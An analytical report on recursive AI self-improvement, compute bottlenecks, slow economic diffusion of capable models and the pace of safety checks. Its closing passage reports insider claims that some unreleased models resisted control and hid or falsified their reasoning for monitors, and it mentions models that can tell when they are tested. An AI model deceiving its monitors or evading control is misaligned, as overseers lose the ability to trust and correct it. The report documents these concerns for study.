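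The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit was rising. If the fourfold gain came entirely from the last eight points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold.

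The threshold is uncertain too. Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and using that figure instead of threefold would cut the threshold to about 7%. But OpenAI's use of research compute for coding agents has grown greatly, and if research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the return on that effort is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration, and is mainly useful for identifying what companies would have to measure.

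Even a sum above one might not last, because some algorithms can only be improved so far. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, and the loop weakens as researchers use up gains of this kind. Revenue from better models also pays for more chips. This second loop could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, but only as fast as factories and power companies can expand.

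### Why chips might hold the loop back

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it. If the number of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers can write better code and design better experiments, but they eventually run out of ways to get more from each chip. Progress then slows because later ideas take more experiments to find.

Epoch AI made this argument using the production function from the start of this report, with compute as the fixed input. It knew of no good estimate of r for AI research, so it borrowed the manufacturing value, −0.4. It concluded that a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. In Forethought's reply, Tom Davidson calculates that the same value would limit software progress to about six times its current speed, however many AI researchers a company ran. Estimates of r from across the economy range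 from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed at about 2 to 100 times today's.

Davidson finds any maximum speed-up below ten times implausible. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher, and the median answer was six times. If they were right, a company could reach Epoch AI's maximum with human talent alone, and superhuman researchers would add nothing. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but Davidson also lists things that abundant AI labour could do in a laboratory and not in a factory, such as stopping unpromising runs early and testing ideas on much smaller models, and only one of these approaches would need to work.

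Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests it matters sooner, since with 1,000 times the labour, progress would be about 10 times as fast at r = −0.2 and about 32 times as fast at r = 0.

Setting r to zero removes the maximum speed, but compute can still prevent a software explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill (2025), examines this case and gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. AI labour then expands only the remaining third of the effort, which cuts the effective return to research about threefold, to below one. An explosion needs an effective return above one, so the return before that cut would have to be above three. The debate about r therefore leaves out the weight on compute,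 which matters as much as how easily labour can replace compute.

In 2025, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year and without new hardware, at 10–40%. If effective compute tripled each year, the same gain would take more than ten years.

### What company budgets show

If compute and researchers are good substitutes, a company should shift heavily towards compute when chips get cheaper. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, looks for this shift at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It compares research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024.

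As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that compute's share of their research spending rose. That gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

But the largest models were also growing, so an experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 is tiny today. In a second version of the analysis, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

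If the elasticity is above one, AI labour can replace scarce compute, and an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If it is below one, scarce compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

I would not put much weight on either number. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated a much larger share for research, with experiments taking about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the second version, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant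 in the data, so the analysis can't show how companies respond when those experiments become scarcer. The headcounts also include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites.

### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The disagreement is about which experiments are informative. Suppose a company keeps the same chips and makes its algorithms ten times as efficient. It can now run ten times as many experiments at last year's level of capability. But its best model has improved by the same factor, so it can run no more experiments near the new frontier than it could near the old one. The company's supply of useful experiments has therefore grown tenfold if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not at all if they need near-frontier models.

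Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the growing training runs may have produced much of the measured progress themselves. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

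C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles it to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the company then doubles T to 200, capability jumps to 40,000, because some of the unused ideas start to work. Someone who looked only at the results would see a burst of algorithmic progress. In a world like this, automated researchers could pile up excellent ideas that no existing cluster was large enough to use.

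Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that real progress partly depends on scale. Of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency they could account for between 2012 and 2023, changes that work better at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. But a method that becomes more valuable with scale can still show promise in a small test. In their small comparison, the transformer was already several times as efficient as the older design. Small experiments can therefore be useful for research if they rank ideas in the right order, even if they understate the gains. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also treats the transfer of improvements from small models to large ones as a crux.

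A different kind of small experiment suggests that better data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of the best public recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Automated researchers could try to improve data too, and Cunningham and colleagues think that post-training data may be easier to automate and expand than filtered web text, where the gains may come only once. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 1e19 FLOP, about a fifty-millionth of the compute for Grok 4, and Mohri and colleagues found that larger models benefit less from filtering, so it is hard to know how much of the twelvefold gain would hold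 for frontier models.

Epoch AI points out two errors in earlier analyses of an intelligence explosion. Some analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting this makes an explosion more likely. They also ignored innovations that work only at scale, and accounting for these makes an explosion less likely.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that most models of the loop treat enough weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one. No number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. It defines capability more narrowly than the rest of this report does, as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference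 compute on those tasks, so doing the same task better also counts as a gain in efficiency.

An explosion in AI research requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster, but the remaining human tasks limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks. The return on each kind of progress is how much it grows for a given growth in research effort, and both returns must be above one for an explosion to occur.

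The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. These logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the return is 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep the loop going. The 0.92 is pooled from four estimates that differ widely. Dividing each by 0.86 gives the returns in the last column.

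| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost of a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Pretraining gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues. If only the gains in that row remained available once a company stopped adding compute, efficiency would fall far short of the condition. The first row is closest to what the model requires because it measures the cost of running AI, but it is based on a small set of open models over a short period.

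Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45 using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. On that assumption, the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the horizon's growth towards the return, because the rest came from more training compute.

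This is probably too generous. A task's length is a poor guide to whether it needs judgement. An expert needs much less time to choose between two proposals than to do the engineering jobs that agents now finish unaided. If people keep doing short tasks like that, the human share of research will shrink more slowly than the horizon suggests.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates:

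| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The 49% depends on input ranges chosen to cover a scattered literature, so, as Tadepalli stresses, it is not the probability that an explosion will happen. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is more informative. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

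The model also leaves out experimental compute and any limit from training compute, so it shows what AI labour could do if researchers never had to wait for chips to test their ideas. The published central estimates of the return to software research that Tadepalli collects lie between 0.8 and 4. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill assume, an explosion would need a return of three, and most of the estimates are lower than that. AI with better research taste than any human would make an explosion more likely, but Tadepalli's model leaves that out too.

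### What the acceleration of 2026 can show

The best evidence against a very tight compute limit is METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the interval around this estimate is roughly 1.3 to 3 and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires the pace of progress to double for reasons plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares only that it "may imminently meet" it.

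Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress rules out the strongest versions of the compute objection, because the growth of labour accelerated and the growth of compute did not. The production function supports this, since with equal weights and r at −1, progress could never quite double however much labour a company added. But a doubling does little to distinguish between higher values of r. It would take 4 times the labour at r = 0, 4.5 times at r = −0.2 and 5.2 times at r = −0.4, and nobody can measure AI labour accurately enough to tell these apart. Davidson therefore still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without a self-sustaining explosion.

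Whether AI caused the doubling is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, notes that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly about a year later. Anthropic may just have adopted the same method later, in which case the doubling is weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't check, and both explanations could be partly right. Davidson allows for this, attributing some of the recent speed-up to progress having become easier.

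OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss avoid that problem because they measure base models before reinforcement learning. Pachocki published them partly to give developers a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

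Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, the sevenfold acceleration mentioned earlier. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. The faster fall is hard to explain by steady growth in compute alone, because under the Chinchilla law each further tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

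An explosion would produce a curve like this, but so would a company catching up after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives the second explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once, on chips that had accumulated in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If the burst includes progress that the delay held back, averaging over the delay and the burst makes more sense. From the start of 2024 to November 2026, the fitted lines imply an average fall of about 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the old rate rather than seven times.

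I find the catch-up explanation more convincing for most of the jump, because it fits the timing and needs no new mechanism. It also weakens the data as evidence about compute. If OpenAI's progress resumed when it managed to train larger models, the episode shows how much its methods depended on scale, as the compute objection predicts. AI agents may still have helped fix the pretraining problems, but the loss figures can't show how much.

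Loss also misses a large part of progress. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. By the 6.5 figure that Cunningham and colleagues use, this 22-point gap is equivalent to about a thirtyfold increase in training compute. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same loss, capability still rises about half as fast as it does at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). A laboratory short of pretraining compute could therefore keep improving its models in other ways, though reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute.

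In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) made Anthropic's loss curve public as well. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

Companies could test the compute limit more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the supply of AI labour as well. If teams with more agents but no more chips made nearly as much progress as teams with more of both, compute would not yet be limiting their progress. Such an experiment is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest surveying research managers, at almost no cost, about how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with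 both.

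## Why do capable models change the world more slowly than their test scores suggest?

Models that can solve famous problems in mathematics have so far had little visible effect on productivity. They still lack some abilities that tests rarely measure, and much of the world's work also waits for things a better model would not supply, such as the result of a clinical trial. As of late 2026, the missing abilities probably matter more in most office work, while these delays matter more in medicine and the experimental sciences.

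### Two explanations and what they predict

The first explanation is that the models are not yet good enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) points out that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace a video editor, and says that current models are worse than people at almost everything. Patel attributes much of this to how poorly they learn. After six months in a job, a new employee knows which customers complain and which shortcuts the boss dislikes. A model's parameters normally stay the same while it works, so it relies on notes and whatever fits in its prompt. A model also can't lift a patient or rewire a house without a capable robot.

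The second explanation is that the models are good enough, and firms, laws, physical experiments and a lack of trust cause the delay. Anthropic sells scientific capability, but its *Claude accelerates protein design* says many of the obstacles in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with core scientific capabilities.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If models lack ability | If other limits cause the delay |
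|---|---|---|
| A much better model comes out | Its effects show within months | Little changes at first |
| Models stop improving | Effects soon level off | Effects keep growing for years as firms adapt |
| Two similar firms use the same model | They get similar results | The firm that has reorganised does much better |
| Work piles up | Where people correct the model | At steps the model does not perform |

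Both manual tasks and biological processes slow laboratory work. Better robots could take over the routine handling of samples, but they would not make a cell divide sooner. Developers also hold back some of their strongest models for safety reasons, which delays the models' effects regardless of these limits.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The best recent evidence on reliability comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

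Kelly and colleagues then applied a much stricter standard. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would have passed 61% of families. They did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

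This doesn't show that models are less reliable than people, because the human volunteers took the test only once. They got 90.8% of the original questions right without calculators. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so models fail more often on this test than in ordinary use.

The pattern of errors is more useful evidence for the first explanation. A model that fails one question is only slightly more likely to fail its close variants, so a manager can't easily list the tasks it shouldn't be given. Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model checking the first may therefore catch fewer mistakes than a firm would hope.

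Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, its pass rate fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic task families but by only 3 points on visual ones. Extra inference compute is therefore a poor substitute for a better model in visual work.

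Small error rates matter most in long jobs. If a job has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 95%. An ordinary test would show a gain of less than one point, but it could determine whether a firm lets the model work alone. Reliability is also improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the families in the exam, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 74%.

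Until a firm trusts a model, someone has to check its work, and the time this takes can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose a person takes an hour to write a report, and a model gets nine reports in ten right. If checking takes 10 minutes and the person rewrites the bad ones, the average report takes 16 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average is 56 minutes. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% lowers that only to about 51 minutes, so most of the saving comes when the firm stops checking every report. The firm makes that decision, but it depends on the model's record, so a delay that looks like institutional caution may result from a capability problem.

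### More ideas than laboratories can test

Science is a good test of the second explanation because researchers have adopted AI quickly and still do much of their work in laboratories. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that leaves time for about a fifth more work.

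The backlog of untested hypotheses grew for 41% of the scientists and shrank for 25%. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and it recorded their impressions instead of measuring their output. Still, the direction of the results is what we would expect under the second explanation.

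Automating the laboratory would relieve some of this pressure. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories so far mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders.

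A backlog can also result from poor judgement about what to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one of them turns out to be right. If AI triples the number of hypotheses without improving them, the laboratory still makes one discovery a year and its backlog grows. If AI instead picks better candidates, so that three of the 20 are right, discoveries triple with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how an agent making this choice has to weigh an idea's plausibility and cost against how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Models have done badly at choosing between research proposals, so their poor judgement may cause some of the delay that scientists blame on the laboratory.

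Checking AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, according to Codreanu's comments to Hall. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT and found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to carry out research tasks. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Saving time on these is useful, but writing a paper faster doesn't shorten the experiment it reports.

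### The economics of weak links

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses an older idea, Baumol's cost disease, to explain why progress on some tasks does so little for the whole economy. When an industry such as farming becomes very productive, its share of the economy often shrinks, while services that improve slowly take a larger share. Growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

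Jones and Tonetti use this logic to calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the thinking work someone could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third.

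| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited thinking work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At the preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited thinking work would raise output by less than 20%. This result is very sensitive to σ. It also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle, and output would rise further if they moved into the remaining tasks.

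Automation also spreads to new tasks over time. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if this spread had stopped in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth since then, or 57% with a lower elasticity. The most questionable input is the historical pace of automation, which they measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement".

The model's forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, incomes in this faster version become infinite before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

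Critics mostly attack the assumption that the weak links will improve slowly. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks together. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements earn most. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, based on earlier automation than Jones expects. I find the first objection persuasive for tasks that are slow because nobody has had enough reason to improve them. It is less persuasive for tasks limited by biology or the law, such as drug development.

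### A ten-year drug project

Suppose a drug needs three years of thinking, to find a target and design a molecule, followed by seven years of clinical trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, that stage takes about 11 days. The whole project still takes 7.03 years instead of 10, which is only 1.4 times as fast.

| Change | Total time in years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
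| Thinking 100 times faster | 7.03 | 1.4 |
| Trials twice as fast | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.8 |

Halving the time spent on trials saves more than nearly eliminating the time spent thinking. Real trials often take longer than in this example. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites data from 2011 to 2020 in which drugs took about 10.5 years to get from the first human trials to approval. Phase I, which mainly tests safety, took 2.3 years. Phase II, which looks for early signs of benefit, took 3.6 years, and phase III, which tests the drug in many more patients, took 3.3. The regulatory process took 1.3 years, so instant approval would not have changed the total much.

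The example counts only how long one successful drug takes. Most drugs fail in trials, and AI could help a great deal by designing and choosing better ones. If that raises the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, patients get twice as many new treatments from the same number of trials, even if each trial takes just as long.

### Which trials could be shorter?

AI agents could shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about 10 weeks by speeding up tasks such as recruiting patients and interpreting data, according to an analysis by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development reported in Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that the median cancer drug spent 75 months in clinical development, so 10 weeks is about 3% of the total.

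A more effective drug could shorten a trial by years, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is designed to detect. A trial that needs 800 patients, recruits 20 a month and follows the last one for two years takes 64 months. If the drug works twice as well, the trial needs only 200 patients and takes 34 months. A better model could shorten a trial without any change in the rules, by designing a better drug or identifying the patients a drug helps most. Cancer drugs that companies developed for particular groups of patients spent a median of 59 months in clinical development, compared with 94 months for other cancer drugs. Other differences between the drugs may explain some of that gap.

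Even a very effective drug still needs the two years of follow-up. Regulators can shorten them by accepting a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogates, complete development about three years faster. But *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found no such advantage among recent treatments for rare diseases. Nineteen drugs that combined accelerated approval with other fast-track programmes took 7.2 years, the same as the median for the whole group. Much shorter projects are possible, since one drug, adagrasib, took 2.9 years.

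The Covid-19 vaccines are the best-known example of fast clinical development. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that the fastest two took eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years for infectious-disease medicines in the European Union. The virus was spreading so fast that trials soon recorded enough infections to compare the groups, and governments paid companies to build up production before the results came in. A drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds has neither advantage. At the other extreme, the antibiotic oritavancin took about 18.6 years, during which an application was withdrawn and the manufacturing process changed repeatedly.

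Models might eventually predict trial outcomes well enough to replace part of a trial. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives a reason for doubt, which is that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells in dishes and from animals, and these are imperfect guides to human biology. It argues for many more small, early trials to supply human data. If models need that data to improve, slow trials also limit how capable future models can become.

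### Can AI workers get round slow firms?

Most industries have no equivalent of a phase III trial, so slow change there needs another explanation. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the best-known one. It distinguishes the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. Diffusion takes longer because people have to learn new habits, firms have to reorganise, and organisations in risky fields rightly want evidence before they rely on a new system.

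History offers some support. Factory owners gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned the factory around many small motors. Jones notes that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. In a preliminary study, *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find patterns in the national accounts consistent with firms having invested too little in reorganising themselves to get the full benefit of AI.

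The usual reply is that an AI worker requires much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. It can use the same email, documents and software as a remote employee, and it can help with the reorganising. If old firms are still too slow, new ones can start with AI workers and take their customers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding such "digital labor" to growth models as an input that expands with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human workers, but acknowledges that building this extension is much harder than proposing it.

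Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models the extreme case where computers, given enough compute, can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. Computers eventually take over everything that growth depends on, and output then grows at the same rate as the supply of compute. Even automating science does not produce an infinite explosion in this model. But Restrepo assumes that AI systems need no human input or guidance, and he describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there.

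The reply therefore relies on abilities that models still lack, according to the first explanation. An AI employee that can't learn a firm's unwritten rules needs a person to work alongside it, and then the firm does have to reorganise. If models learned on the job as well as people do, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be much weaker for ordinary offices. It would weaken less for banking or medicine, where a new company staffed entirely by AI would still need a licence or a successful trial.

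Software development comes closest to the conditions the reply depends on. The work is already digital, tests give quick feedback, and programmers rarely need permission to try a new tool. Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold in early 2026, when software development drove much of the demand for AI, and it could not have grown that fast if customers had been slow to adopt the technology.

### Productivity and jobs in 2026

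National statistics show little clear gain from using AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Those gains come from building AI and from shareholders' spending, so they would exist even if nobody found the models useful. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from using AI "debatable and not large".

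The weak-link model predicts small gains even when adoption is fast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that infinitely productive software would add about 2% to GDP at an elasticity of 0.5, and real models are far from infinitely productive. Spending on AI also remains small relative to the economy. Anthropic's annualised revenue in May was equal to about 0.15% of American GDP. If all its customers were American and gained three times what they paid, national output would rise by less than 0.5%. Furman's figures therefore can't show whether weak models or slow adoption by firms is to blame.

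Employment shows a larger change, but its cause is unclear. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The report lists AI as a possible cause.

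AI is probably not the whole explanation, because the decline began in the spring of 2023, when models could do very little office work without help, and many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. But cautious firms would also respond to a useful new tool by hiring less, since leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than redesigning a department. The missing jobs amount to about 1% of American employment. If AI had replaced all of them with no loss of output, labour productivity would be roughly 1% higher after three and a half years, an increase that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

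Better models would not automatically mean fewer jobs either. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that the country now has more radiologists and that their pay has risen. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

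## Can models be checked and secured as fast as they are built?

Models cannot currently be checked and secured as fast as they are built. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more capable than the ones they sell, and in late 2026 doubts about safety are delaying the release of some of them. Money and staff can shorten parts of the delay within months, especially the computer security work. Other parts depend on knowledge nobody has yet, such as how to predict a model's behaviour in real use if it can tell when it is being tested.

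### What a safe release requires

Developers need alignment methods, which train a model to pursue the goals people intend, and evaluations whose results predict how it will behave in use. They also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model without the developer's safeguards. Outside evaluators check the developers' claims, and officials judge whether the results are good enough. The last column of the table gives rough estimates.

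| Input | Main shortage | Time needed to expand it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Knowledge | Months for known failures, unknown for the rest |
| Evaluations that predict behaviour | Knowledge | Days for more tests, unknown for tests that models can't recognise |
| Security of model weights | Skilled staff | Months for ordinary attackers, perhaps years for hostile states |
| Outside evaluators | Experienced people and access | Months for a small team, years for a profession |
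| Officials who can judge the results | People and legal powers | Years |

These inputs are complements, because a company that discovers a danger and holds a model back gains little if someone steals the weights in the meantime. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, makes this argument in an interview by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He thinks that frontier laboratories are not secure enough to delay a very powerful model safely, and that their risk assessment is probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong.

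### Models that exist but are not on sale

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

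On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the missing input was working safeguards, it makes sense that Anthropic released the model once it had built them. The Next Web instead presents the reversal as part of a paradox, in which Anthropic warns the public about its own technology and then sells it.

The evidence from November suggests a harder problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in some internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the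 people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

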